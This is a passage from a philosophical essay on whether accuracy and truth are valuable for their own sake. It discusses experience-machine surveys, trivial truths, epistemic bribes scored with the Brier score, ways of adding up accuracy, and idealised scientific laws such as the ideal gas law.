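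People who answer questions about the machine may not keep these judgements apart. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise this worry about a version in which two lives feel the same, but only one of them involves really writing the novel and making the discoveries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they think we prefer the real life partly because it contributes to the world, which is a moral reason and has no bearing on whether the life is better for the person living it. Their explanation helps the hedonist but not someone who holds the accuracy view, because novels and discoveries benefit other people, and a preference for a life that produces them need not be a preference for accuracy.

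### Experiments with the machine

For decades philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse the machine, and that their refusal refuted hedonism. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, listed 28 scholars who had written this. He and others then began asking people whether they would refuse it.

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard tried this on students and published the results in 2010. The McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces his story, in which a Mr Smith comes to the door and explains that neurophysiologists have plugged the reader's brain into an experience machine by mistake. The reader then has to choose whether to leave. In one version the reader is really an inmate of a maximum security prison, and in another a multimillionaire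 artist in Monaco.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to design a fairer choice. He surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, and gave one group Nozick's original story. Another group was asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy, and surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

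In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later used the same website to offer people a machine for themselves. Life in it would be vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, but they would meet only simulated people. In a second version, their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and would have no further contact with them.

| The choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
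|---|---|---|
| Leave reality for Nozick's machine (Weijers, 2013) | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up in prison (De Brigard, 2010) | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco (De Brigard, 2010) | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable (Weijers, 2013) | 77 students | 55% |
| Boris, with both lives equally enjoyable (Rowland) | 81 online workers | 10% |
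| Enter a far more enjoyable machine alone (Weijers, 2018) | 140 online workers | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines (Weijers, 2018) | 101 online workers | 68% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this explanation, people who refuse to enter the machine and people who refuse to leave it both want to stay where they are, and neither group cares much about reality. He still defends this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding that risk aversion may also play a part.

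The prison version is weak evidence for his explanation, because a person could prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell without any bias. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless relies on it when it reports that only 13 per cent, or three of 24 students, chose reality in the reversed case. The Monaco version is better evidence, because half the students turned down an attractive life that was also real. But 24 students is a small group, and they may have been thinking of the people they would lose. Basil Smith made this objection in 2011. He also tried a reversed story on a more varied group of people in two countries, stressing that anyone who left the machine would have to start life anew. In that survey 71 per cent stayed, compared with 59 per cent in a similar version of De Brigard's.

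Weijers's surveys give a rough idea of how large the bias is. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the story of Boris than in Nozick's story. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions in the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Only the last change deals with the status quo alone, though asking about a stranger probably reduces the bias too. About a third of the students who rejected Nozick's machine gave reasons that his story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

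So the original 84 per cent who chose reality are poor evidence that people value it for itself, but the results for Boris do not rule this out. A consistent hedonist would send Boris to the machine, since the story makes it far more enjoyable. Yet 45 per cent of the students said that reality was best for him, so they thought it worth giving up a good deal of pleasure for. The other 55 per cent may also value reality, but value that much extra pleasure more. Rowland thinks many people weigh the two like this, which would also explain why so many more of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison than to Monaco.

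Rowland's survey, the closest in design to Ross's comparison, described two equally pleasant lives, so choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the survey as severely flawed because it didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. This is too harsh, since Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

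The encyclopedia's other criticism is stronger. In Rowland's story, Boris gives up nothing by living in reality, so even someone 99 per cent sure of hedonism should choose reality for him, in case hedonism is wrong. The choice therefore can't show how much people value reality. Ross's comparison has the same limitation, because the people in his better universe give up nothing for their understanding.

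The surveys also suggest that much of what people value in reality is other people. In Weijers's 2018 surveys, most respondents refused the machine when their friends would stay behind, but most accepted it when their friends had already gone. In both cases, anyone who plugged in would spend the rest of their life falsely believing they were talking to real friends. If respondents had objected mainly to that false belief, their friends' departure should have made much less difference.

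A study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven points the other way. When they offered people a pill instead of a machine, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Part of the rise may be because a pill is more familiar than a machine. The pill also changes only how people feel, not how they perceive the world, so someone who cares about accuracy has less reason to refuse it.

Philosophers are used to following the rules of a thought experiment, but Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that their answers are no safer to rely on than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers misread or resisted some part of the story, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

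Nearly all the surveys about Nozick's machine ask what is best for a person. K. Inglis came closer to Ross's question in 2021. She asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that supplies constant pleasure, something like the high from heroin. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future that we should try to achieve. The result counts against a world with only pleasure, but the beings in it have lost friendship and activity as well as knowledge, so the survey doesn't show how much of the loss comes from losing truth.

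### Explaining the love of truth away

Even if people value truth for its own sake, they might do so for reasons unrelated to whether it is good. Wrenn argues that if we would have the same intuitions even if truth had no value of its own, they are no evidence that it has any. Besides conditioning, he suggests two causes of these intuitions. One is that caring about truth tends to be good for people, which would explain why they approve of it. The other is that belief may be, by definition, a state whose function is to represent the world. Anyone who thinks of herself as a believer would then see complete accuracy as a goal, much as a chess player sees checkmate as one.

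The appeal to usefulness applies equally well to pleasure. Animals that enjoyed food and hated injury left more offspring, so people would value pleasure for its own sake whether or not it was good. If this kind of explanation discredits the love of truth, it also seems to discredit the love of pleasure. A hedonist can answer that we feel directly how good pleasure is, while nothing feels different when a belief happens to be true. This answer has some force, and it may give pleasure a firmer claim than truth to being good in itself. But it assumes that whatever is good must be felt to be good, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

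A less flattering explanation is that people profess to love truth because they want to look good. The economist Robin Hanson traces many professed motives to this wish. Someone who says she loves truth for its own sake presents herself as honest and serious-minded, and she gains from this whether or not truth has any value. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect people to praise truth in public and avoid it in private when it is unwelcome, and they often do. But Weijers's student surveys were anonymous, so the students had little to gain by impressing whoever collected their forms, and many still chose reality for Boris at the expense of his pleasure. A habit of looking good may persist when nobody is watching, so the surveys don't rule out this explanation, but it accounts for hypocrisy about truth better than for private sacrifices for it.

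Matthew Silverstein offers a hedonist explanation, arguing that the desire for pleasure lies behind all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. This is hard to believe as it stands, because people who refuse the machine are turning down the more pleasant option, and Silverstein has to say that an unconscious desire for pleasure makes them do it.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, had a better version, which Jim Hutchinson discusses in *Why can't what is true be valuable?*. Sidgwick observed that the pleasures of art and study come only to people who are absorbed in something other than their own pleasure. A biologist who keeps asking herself whether she is enjoying the microscope will not enjoy it much. Hedonists can therefore recommend that scholars love truth for its own sake, and can explain why a scholar like Ross would be so sure that it is good in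 itself. But this explanation fits scholars much better than it fits the people in Rowland's survey, who did not take part for the pleasures of study and mostly said that reality matters in itself.

Bernard Williams argued from the usefulness of truth to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he held that every society needs people who take care to find out what is true and sincerely tell others what they believe, because nobody can see everything for himself. But if people valued truthfulness only for its benefits, they would have no reason to be truthful whenever lying benefited them more, and others could not rely on what they said. Williams concluded that no human society can manage with a purely instrumental view of truthfulness, because people get its benefits only if they value it for more than those benefits.

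Wrenn could accept all of this and still deny that truth is good in itself, since he allows that people may do well to care about it for its own sake. Williams, by contrast, thought that truthfulness is good in itself if people need to treat it that way and can make sense of doing so alongside the other things they value. Even if he is right, his argument concerns what people are disposed to do. It gives the nurse a reason not to lie, but it doesn't show that a universe with more knowledge is better than one with less.

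Veli Mitova defends the final value of truth in another way, by arguing that inquiry is valuable for its own sake and that truth inherits some of this value. Her reason is that some goals get their value from the pursuits that aim at them. For most climbers, for example, a summit may be worth reaching only because climbing is worthwhile. To support the claim that inquiry is valuable for its own sake, she appeals to epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people as knowers, as when a committee ignores a witness because of her accent. We might add that even if the committee reached the right decision and the witness lost nothing else, it would still seem to have wronged her. This would be hard to explain if taking part in inquiry were only a means to other benefits.

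Mitova's argument would give truth final value, but only through its connection with inquiry. If people in Ross's better universe had woken up knowing the laws of physics, without any inquiry, it isn't clear that their knowledge would make that universe better on her argument. One might also object that inquiry seems worthwhile largely because it can lead to truth, in which case truth and inquiry would each have to get value from the other.

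### What is truth worth giving up?

Wrenn's most serious challenge to the accuracy view builds on his headache example, which suggested that nobody has to make even a small sacrifice for a useless truth. He thinks the number of truths makes no difference, so someone who refuses a ten-minute headache in exchange for a billion useless truths still makes no mistake. Yet if each of those truths were worth even a little, a billion of them should be worth a headache. He therefore thinks the best explanation is that each is worth nothing.

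Wrenn considers the reply that truth is a special kind of good that can't be compared with pleasure or beauty. He answers that we can compare them, at least in one direction, since anyone choosing between a useless truth and an end to starvation ought to choose the end to starvation. He also doubts that truth always beats other goods of the mind. In his example, two oracles answer useless questions. One is right 60 per cent of the time but gives no reasons, and her answers sound implausible. The other is right 59.9 per cent of the time and supports her answers with good arguments. Someone who prefers the second oracle gives up a little truth for better reasons, and Wrenn sees no mistake in that.

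The step from "very little" to "nothing" depends on an assumption about how value adds up. A billion truths might together be worth very little if each added less than the one before. Wrenn mentions this possibility in a note but sets it aside, on the grounds that a thing's intrinsic value shouldn't depend on its relations to other things. But the accuracy view requires only final value, which can depend on such relations. On Moore's theory it usually would, and he would not have expected to find it in a collection of unconnected facts that interest nobody.

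Wrenn's question about how much we should give up for truth also applies to Ross's universes. Suppose that everyone in the universe with more understanding has one ten-minute headache in her life, and that no one in the other universe has it. Calling the ignorant universe better for this reason seems like a mistake, much like refusing to give up a bite of cake to save a great painting. Wrenn could reply that we are still thinking of the practical benefits of knowledge, such as vaccines, and it is hard to rule that out. But the reply is less convincing here than it is for useless facts, because people who have never benefited from knowing how stars form still seem to be in a better state for knowing it. If the headaches lasted for years, the answer would change, but Ross, Moore and Nozick give no argument that settles exactly how long they would have to last.

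Some final value therefore remains, but it belongs mainly to understanding and to truths about things that somebody cares about. It can outweigh small discomforts. The surveys suggest that many people would sacrifice more than a little comfort to live in reality, but they would do so for friends and real achievements as well as for true beliefs. These arguments give no reason to think that accuracy alone could justify serious unhappiness. The nurse can regret that her patient is wrong about his daughter and still be right to let him die without knowing.

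## The grains-of-sand problem: which truths count, and how accuracy adds up

Suppose a man spends an afternoon at the beach carefully counting grains of sand. By evening he has a true belief that nobody wants, including him. Ernest Sosa made a case of this kind famous in 2003. Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, supposes that somebody offers the number for free, and he thinks no sensible person would be interested even then. This counts against the view that the truth has some value, which the wasted afternoon outweighs.

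The case resembles Piller's string of letters, and a defender of accuracy can again reply that the truth has a value too small to notice. But she also has to explain why other truths are worth so much more. Suppose an inquirer may open only one of two doors. Behind one is the distance in millimetres between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. She will choose the fact about stars. Yet each door hides one truth, and neither is truer than the other, so it seems the inquirer must care about something besides truth.

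This is a problem for veritism, the view that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good. It is especially a problem for the version that Pritchard attributes to Alvin Goldman, on which all truths have equal epistemic value and the aim is to have as many true beliefs as possible. The man on the beach, who can add a truth with every handful, would then do better than a physicist who works on a hard question for ten years and fails. William Alston noted that a person with this aim could not do better than memorise telephone directories. Replacing truth with knowledge doesn't help, because the man on the beach knows how many grains he has counted.

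### Which truths count

The simplest reply is that a truth counts only if somebody is interested in it. Perrine (2020), in *On Some Arguments for Epistemic Value Pluralism*, finds this reply in Goldman's 1999 book, where the value of a belief depends partly on whether the believer is interested in the question. If Perrine is right, Goldman's view was less crude than the one Pritchard attributes to him. The reply also fits the earlier finding that truths have final value mainly when they concern things somebody cares about.

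But interest is an unreliable guide to importance. Some people are fascinated by sand, and before the twentieth century nobody was interested in how molecular hydrogen collapses into stars. If interest alone determined value, a government could improve its citizens' minds by distracting them from hard questions and getting them excited about easy ones. A defender of this view can avoid the problem by counting only the interests people would have if they were well informed, but then she has to explain why a well-informed person should be more interested in one question than another.

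In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) argues that no one has shown that the two doors hide the same amount of truth. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only that he has a daughter. An inquirer who prefers the longer claim gets more truth, so her preference is no evidence that she wants anything other than truth. The word "and" makes the difference obvious here, but grammar often hides it. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" combines two claims, that Socrates was alive and that he no longer is. "John is a bachelor" contains more information than "John is male", although the sentences have the same form. Treanor compares measuring truth by counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting the swigs it takes to empty the bottle. The fact about stars may be worth more simply because it contains more truth.

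Treanor is right that the argument from the two doors assumes a measure of truth that nobody has supplied. But he hasn't supplied one either, so he can't show that the second door hides more truth. Comparing quantities of truth also seems unlikely to give the right answer. If the first door hid the distances between every pair of grains on the beach, instead of a single distance, it would hide an enormous amount of truth by most standards, and an inquirer would still choose the stars. Pritchard similarly argues that a long conjunction of pointless claims can be complex and insignificant, while a deep truth can be simple. Treanor could insist that the fact about stars still contains more truth than the list, but then "more truth" would begin to mean "more important truth".

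Any such measure would also depend on a choice of vocabulary, as Miller's weather words showed. Perrine suggests that a veritist could benefit from this by holding that true beliefs are worth more when they concern more natural properties. That would explain why truths about organic chemistry seem better than truths about the left side of somebody's visual field. But mass was Armstrong's example of a genuine property, and the exact mass of one grain of sand is as trivial as its distance from the next grain.

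Pritchard's own reply is that choosing the stars is what we would expect from someone who loves truth, so it is odd to treat her choice as evidence that she loves something else. He proposes that we ask what an intellectually virtuous inquirer seeks and define the fundamental epistemic good as whatever that is. Such an inquirer differs from someone who merely has sharp senses. People are born with eyesight, but they become observant by imitating observant people, and they do so because they want to find things out. The virtuous inquirer wants truth for its own sake, and she wants substantial contact with reality, which she can't get by piling up true beliefs about sand.

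Sergei Levin objected that this is circular, because it defines the virtuous inquirer by her preference for important truths and then explains their importance by her preference. Pritchard answers that we already know what good inquirers are like, and that his critics rely on this knowledge when they say which door she would open. This meets the charge of circular definition but doesn't explain her choice, for which she presumably has a reason. If her reason is that the fact about stars gives her a better grip on reality, then that better grip makes the truth important, and her virtue is only a sign of it. Pritchard admits that he can't say precisely what such a grip is.

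Thomas Hurka gives a more definite account, on which knowledge is worth more when it is general and when it explains other things. The fact about hydrogen clouds applies to stars throughout the universe and helps explain why they exist, while the distance between two grains applies to one pair and explains almost nothing. Both conditions matter, since "no grain of sand weighs as much as a house" is extremely general but nobody needs to learn it. On Hurka's account, the fact about stars was important before anyone took an interest in it, and a complete list of distances on the beach ranks near the bottom in value, however long it is.

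Hurka's standard works less well for particular facts. Discovering who ordered a massacre may explain less than a minor law about how paint dries, but most people would think the discovery more important. A defender could say that it matters morally but has little value as knowledge. This is hard to believe, since a good historian might devote her life to such a discovery. Explanations also often contain simplifications that are strictly false, and Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding doesn't always require truth.

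A defender probably has to use both standards, counting a truth for more if it explains a great deal or if people have good reason to care about it. She can then explain why truths about grains of sand are worth so little. But she needs something besides accuracy to set the weights, and she may have to compare the value of knowing a law of physics with the value of knowing a murderer's name.

### Getting to the truth in the right way

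Sosa accepts veritism, but he doubts that other epistemic goods are only means to truth. In his example, which Pritchard discusses, someone is brainwashed into believing the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The victim gains many true beliefs, not all of them trivial, but something is wrong even by the standards of inquiry. Sosa's explanation is that a person who makes a judgement aims to reach the truth through her own competence. An oncologist, unlike a quiz contestant, can't be satisfied with a lucky guess.

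Pritchard replies that the victim has the facts without much understanding of them. If she checked her new beliefs and worked out why they were true, she would gain a better grip on reality by learning more truths. This explains much of what is wrong. But if the brainwashers had also implanted true beliefs about how the facts support one another, Sosa could still say that she had achieved nothing herself. Pritchard would agree, but he would count achievement as a general good, like winning a race, rather than a specifically epistemic one.

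Linda Zagzebski's example of the coffee machine raises a related difficulty, which philosophers call the swamping problem. People value a reliable machine because it makes good coffee, but once they have two equally good cups, they don't care which came from the reliable machine. Most epistemologists think a justified true belief is better than a true belief reached by luck. But if justification matters only because it tends to produce true beliefs, the justified belief should be no better.

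Pritchard answers that a person with a justified belief usually has other true beliefs about the evidence for it. His 2019 article goes further, with the example of a gambler who is convinced that her number will come up at roulette and happens to be right. He says that her belief gives her no contact with reality, so it has no final epistemic value, and he would say the same if she had guessed a fundamental law of nature. This solves the swamping problem but departs somewhat from the accuracy view, because the lucky gambler's belief is exactly as accurate as that of a man who has seen the ball land. If only his belief has final value, closeness to the truth is not enough to give a belief final value, even when the truth is important.

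Greco (2021), in *Pritchard's Case for Veritism*, thinks that veritists have overlooked ways that something can be related to truth besides leading to it. Knowledge partly consists of truth, since nobody can know what is false. A justified belief aims at truth, whether or not it is true. And a belief may come from a love of truth, which could improve it as compassion improves an act. Greco illustrates this with a case from Zagzebski in which the sound of a human voice eases pain, though nobody knows it. Someone who chatters near a patient does as much good as someone who speaks to him out of compassion, but the compassionate act is better.

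Greco's best evidence is the case of a careful thinker whom Descartes's demon feeds nothing but illusions. Her beliefs are false and her methods don't work in her world, but her thinking still seems to have some epistemic value. Greco concludes that a virtuous inquirer loves knowledge, understanding and reasonable belief for their own sakes, and that Pritchard's appeal to such an inquirer therefore supports the view that there are several fundamental goods instead of one.

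Pritchard compares the inquirer to a chef, who tastes her food because she wants it to be delicious, not because tasting is a second goal. Similarly, an inquirer wants to know the truth because she cares about the truth. The comparison works well for an inquirer who can check her results, but less well for the demon's victim, who will never get any truth by being careful. Pritchard says that the victim's methods may be reliable in normal worlds, and that from her own point of view she is doing her best to form true beliefs. But if doing her best is valuable even when it gets her no truth, it is hard to see how it could be valuable only as a means.

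Sylvan, in *Veritism Unswamped*, shows that a veritist can accept much of this. G. E. Moore thought it good to appreciate a beautiful painting. Appreciation is good because beauty is good and appreciation is the proper response to it, not because it produces more beauty. Hurka generalised this into the principle that if something is good for its own sake, so are the proper ways of valuing it. Sylvan applies the principle to belief. A justified belief is good because it shows that the believer values accuracy. It keeps this value even when it turns out to be true, unlike the coffee machine, whose value disappears once the coffee is good.

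On this view accuracy remains the only fundamental epistemic good, because it explains the value of the others. Perrine uses almost the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion, that truth is not the only basic epistemic good. The two positions differ on whether the goodness of accuracy fully explains the goodness of valuing it. This difference matters less for the accuracy view than what they share. On both, a careful thinker can have something valuable that a lucky one lacks, and it is valuable for reasons to do with accuracy.

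### One falsehood for many truths

If accuracy is a quantity that people should increase, they may sometimes have reason to believe something false. Selim Berker describes an atheist scientist who needs money from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and who lies too badly to pretend to be one. If he could make himself believe in God, he would get the grant and replace many errors about important matters with truths. Berker thinks that if the scientist's evidence supports atheism, it would be absurd to say that what he would learn with the money justifies his belief in God.

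People treat other goods differently. A woman who has a tooth pulled accepts some pain now to avoid more later, and nobody thinks she has failed to take pain seriously. But if she adopts one false belief to gain two true ones, she does seem to have failed to take truth seriously, even though all the beliefs are her own.

We can calculate the gain in a case that Hilary Greaves invented in 2013, which *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* discusses as an example of such a bribe. Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is 0, all ten will come out to play. If it is 1, they will roll a fair die and come out only if the number is even.

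We can compare her two options using the Brier score, the squared gap between a credence and the truth. If Emily believes that the first child is there, as she can see, each of the other ten children has a one-half chance of coming out. Her best credence about each of them is then 0.5, which scores 0.25 whether or not the child comes out. If she denies that the first child is there, she is completely wrong about that child, but she can be certain and right about the others.

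| Emily's credence that a child is in front of her | Penalty for the child in front | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She expects to be much more accurate overall if she denies what she can plainly see. A compromise doesn't help. Suppose the chance that the children come out falls evenly from 1 to one half as her credence *q* rises from 0 to 1. With *n* children in the summerhouse, her expected penalty is

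(1 − q)² + n(q/2)(1 − q/2).

With exactly four children, this equals 1 for every value of *q*, so her credence makes no difference. With fewer than four, she does best to be certain that the child is there, and with more than four, to be certain that the child isn't.

The Brier score leads to this result even though it is strictly proper. Propriety guarantees that a person expects her own credences to score best as long as they don't affect the facts. A forecaster's credence in rain doesn't affect the weather, but Emily's credences can affect whether the children come out, so the guarantee doesn't cover her case.

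Emily probably can't choose what to believe about a child in plain view, but that only makes the case unrealistic. If she had a pill that would give her the false belief, a defender who wants to maximise accuracy would have to tell her to take it. Giving important truths more weight doesn't solve the problem either. If the child in front counts three times as much as each of the others, denying that the child is there lowers her accuracy score by 3. Ten other children are no longer enough to make up for that, but thirteen are.

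A better reply is to compare Emily's options while holding the facts fixed. Given that the child is on the grass, a credence of 1 that the child is there is more accurate than a credence of 0, whether or not the other children come out, as long as her other credences stay the same. So by this standard, she should believe the child is there. The reply gives the right answer because it leaves out what her belief would cause. Anyone who adopts it has stopped treating accuracy as a result to produce, at least when deciding what to believe.

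Bjelde (2020), in *Anything but the truth*, would say that Emily should believe her eyes because her evidence supports doing so. He argues that evidence explains judgements about justified belief at least as well as truth does, and better when the two support different judgements. For example, a clairvoyant's beliefs might be likely to be true although he had no evidence for them, but most people would hesitate to call them justified. Bjelde concludes that truth is not a fundamental epistemic value. He allows that truth may best explain why people generally have some reason to want true beliefs, but says this reason isn't epistemic.

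This does little to undermine the accuracy view. Its defender claims that accuracy is good overall, so she can accept that what a person ought to believe depends on the evidence and still say that it is good when the belief is accurate. If somebody slipped Emily the pill in her sleep, and she woke with one false belief and ten true ones, her state of mind might be better than it would have been without the pill, but it wouldn't follow that she had reason to form the false belief herself.

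### Adding up beliefs and minds

Emily has the same eleven questions to answer whatever she believes. People who have opinions on different numbers of questions are harder to compare. We can't just add up their Brier penalties, because someone with no opinions has no penalties and would get a perfect score. If we instead subtract each penalty from 0.25, a credence of one half scores 0, certainty in a truth scores 0.25, and certainty in a falsehood scores −0.75.

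Suppose a woman is certain of a thousand truths, so her total is 250. A man has a credence of only 0.51 in each of thirty thousand truths. His penalty for each is 0.49 squared, or 0.2401, so each adds 0.0099 and his total is 297. By this measure his mind is better than hers, although he is barely more confident in each of those truths than he would be that a coin will land heads.

Derek Parfit found the same problem in ethics. If the best population is the one with the most total happiness, then a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller number of people who are all very happy. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Jennifer Carr pointed out in 2015 that the most natural ways of adding up the value of beliefs lead to a similar conclusion, and Brian Talbot later wrote *Repugnant Accuracy* about it.

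Averaging avoids this result, since the woman scores 0.25 per belief and the man 0.0099. But learning can lower an average. If a doctor is certain of several thousand medical facts and then becomes 90 per cent confident of a correct diagnosis, the new belief scores 0.24 and lowers her average. She could get the highest possible average with a single belief, such as that two and two make four, if she were certain of it and forgot everything else.

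A third method is to count a belief in someone's favour only if it scores above some threshold. Suppose we subtract a threshold of 0.1 from every score. The man's thirty thousand opinions now count heavily against him, as perhaps they should. But a woman who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain, when it does rain, gets 0.09 − 0.1, or −0.01. A hundred such opinions lower her total by 1 point, while one completely mistaken certainty lowers it by 0.85. The method therefore treats a hundred slightly good guesses as worse than one total error, which is hard to accept.

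Talbot thinks the only plausible way out is to say that accuracy about some matters has no value, or almost none. The grains-of-sand example suggests the same, but this raises a problem for Joyce's argument about the laws of probability. Suppose the man's credences of 0.7 and 0.5 were about whether a handful of sand contains an even number of grains, instead of about rain. If accuracy about the handful is worth nothing, he loses nothing by ignoring Joyce's advice to change them. If it is worth even a little, he has a reason to change them, but then accuracy about enough handfuls will be worth more than accuracy about all of physics.

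The defender can give the same reply here as to Wrenn's billion useless truths. She can say that each trivial truth adds less than the one before, and that their total never passes some limit. But then she can no longer calculate a mind's accuracy by adding up separate scores for its beliefs, and many formal results about accuracy assume that she can.

The same choices arise when we add up accuracy across people instead of across one person's beliefs. If total accuracy matters, adding a person whose beliefs are slightly better than chance makes the world better. If average accuracy matters, every newborn makes the world worse for a while because she knows so little. Neither effect gives anyone a reason to have or not have children.

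We also have to decide whether a second person's belief in the same truth is worth as much as the first person's. If it is, a newspaper that tells a hundred million readers the length of a film star's yacht may add more accuracy to the world than a biologist whose discovery only fifty colleagues understand. If it is worth nothing, teachers add nothing to the world's accuracy by teaching what is already known. Most people would want to count the second belief for something, but less than the first, and to give some priority to those who know least. The idea of accuracy doesn't determine how much less or how much priority.

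Trade-offs between minds can be less strange than Emily's. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers for an hour, learn something that corrects the beliefs of thousands of readers, and then tell the volunteers the truth. Many people find this acceptable, but they would probably object if the volunteers were never told, even though a few people's lasting false belief would subtract little from the total gain in accuracy.

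### Promoting accuracy and respecting it

These problems are worst for someone who wants to maximise accuracy. If she weights truths by importance, she doesn't have to count grains of sand, but she still has to accept a bribe like Emily's if it is large enough.

Someone who treats accuracy as one good among several is in a better position, because she can say that other things count against adopting a falsehood to gain new truths. But if she counts ten new truths in favour of adopting it, she still seems to be giving Emily the wrong kind of reason to believe it. Similarly, a man who values friendship doesn't weigh betraying one friend against gaining two others and decide that the loss is slightly greater.

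Sylvan's account best explains what is wrong with such a bargain. Suppose two women perform the same kind act, Alice because she values kindness and Beatrice for the publicity. Alice's act is worth more because it expresses her concern for something good. According to Sylvan, valuing accuracy in a belief involves being disposed to hold it only if it is likely to be accurate given one's reasons. Emily would have no such disposition if she denied that the child was there. She would be using that belief to get other beliefs, and gaining ten truths would not mean that she valued accuracy in holding it.

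Respect of this kind has value, but it doesn't follow that people must always show it. Hurka designed his principle partly to let people who judge acts by their consequences explain why virtue is good, and they could still recommend a disrespectful act if enough good came of it. Sylvan rejects that approach to belief, but he says that *Veritism Unswamped* doesn't argue against it. He also claims only that accuracy is valuable from the epistemic point of view. A defender of the accuracy view therefore has to add two claims, that accuracy is good overall and that its goodness doesn't permit people to believe against their evidence. The cases of Emily and the scientist support the second claim but not the first.

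Respecting accuracy can involve more than avoiding mistakes. Sylvan understands valuing broadly enough to include seeking, protecting and encouraging what is good, so a person who valued accuracy in all these ways would try to find things out and help others do so. But respect alone doesn't determine what to investigate. The head of a research council can fund work on beetles instead of stars without disrespecting truth, so she still needs some view about which truths matter more. She can turn down a proposal to count the sand because the answer would explain nothing and nobody needs it. If a donor offers to pay for ten good studies on condition that she convinces herself of something false, she can also refuse without working out how many truths the studies would produce.

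## The ideal gas law: does science aim at the truth?

A research council that turns down the sand and pays for physics will get theories that explain a great deal, but many of them won't be strictly true. School pupils meet one of these early in chemistry. The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P* of a gas to its volume *V*, its temperature *T* and the amount of gas *n*, with a constant *R* that is the same for every gas:

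PV = nRT.

Squeezing a gas into half the space at the same temperature doubles its pressure. Heating it in a rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises both its temperature and its pressure by a tenth.

Physicists derive the law by imagining molecules as points that fly about in a box and bounce off the walls. A molecule of mass *m* that crosses a box of length *L* at speed *v* hits the same wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds. It bounces straight back, so its momentum changes by 2*mv* each time, and on average it pushes on the wall with a force of *mv*²/*L*. We get the law by adding up these forces for all the molecules and treating temperature as a measure of their average energy of motion. The derivation falsely assumes that molecules take up no room, so that each has the whole box to cross, and that they don't attract one another, so that nothing slows them as they near a wall.

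In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected for both:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V².

Here *b* is roughly the volume that one mole of the molecules (about 6 × 10²³ of them) takes up, and *a* measures how strongly they attract one another. The ideal law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres for one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin. Allowing for the size of the molecules raises this to 25.7, and allowing for their attraction takes off 3.6, leaving 22.1. So the ideal law's figure is about 11 per cent too high.

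Van der Waals's equation isn't exact either, and physicists now have an equation that they can make as precise as they like by adding terms. But chemists still teach and use the ideal law, which is odd if science aims at the truth.

### Why keep a law that is false?

Part of the answer is that the law is easy to use and usually accurate enough. The error shrinks as the gas spreads out, because the molecules then take up a smaller share of the space and are too far apart to attract one another much. The table gives the pressure of one mole of gas at 300 kelvin, in atmospheres.

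| Container | Ideal law, any gas | Van der Waals, carbon dioxide | Van der Waals, helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 24.6 | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| 25 litres | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.986 |

Apart from convenience, the second row also shows that thin gases all behave almost alike. Their pressure depends on the number of molecules, the temperature and the volume, and hardly at all on what the molecules are made of. Van der Waals's equation needs different values of *a* and *b* for each gas, so someone who learned only the accurate figures, one gas at a time, might never notice the similarity.

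Catherine Elgin builds her case against veritism on examples of this kind. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she argues that scientists should leave out such details, because too much information hides the patterns they are trying to understand. She calls a model a felicitous falsehood if it misrepresents a thing in a way that helps people understand it. For example, physicists studying a dripping tap treat the neck of a drop, just before it breaks, as a vertical line with no width, and they ignore gravity. The simplified calculation explains why drops of many different liquids have the same shape as they break off. Similarly, biologists who want to know what natural selection would do by itself represent a species as infinitely large, which removes the effect of chance. In a real population of ten beetles, a gene can disappear by chance.

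If Elgin is right, veritism has a problem besides the one about grains of sand. Science is one of the best examples we have of successful inquiry, yet scientists rely on claims they know to be false. They don't expect to replace all of these claims with truths, and the claims are useful because of their inaccuracies. So it seems a mistake to judge everything in inquiry by how well it leads to truth.

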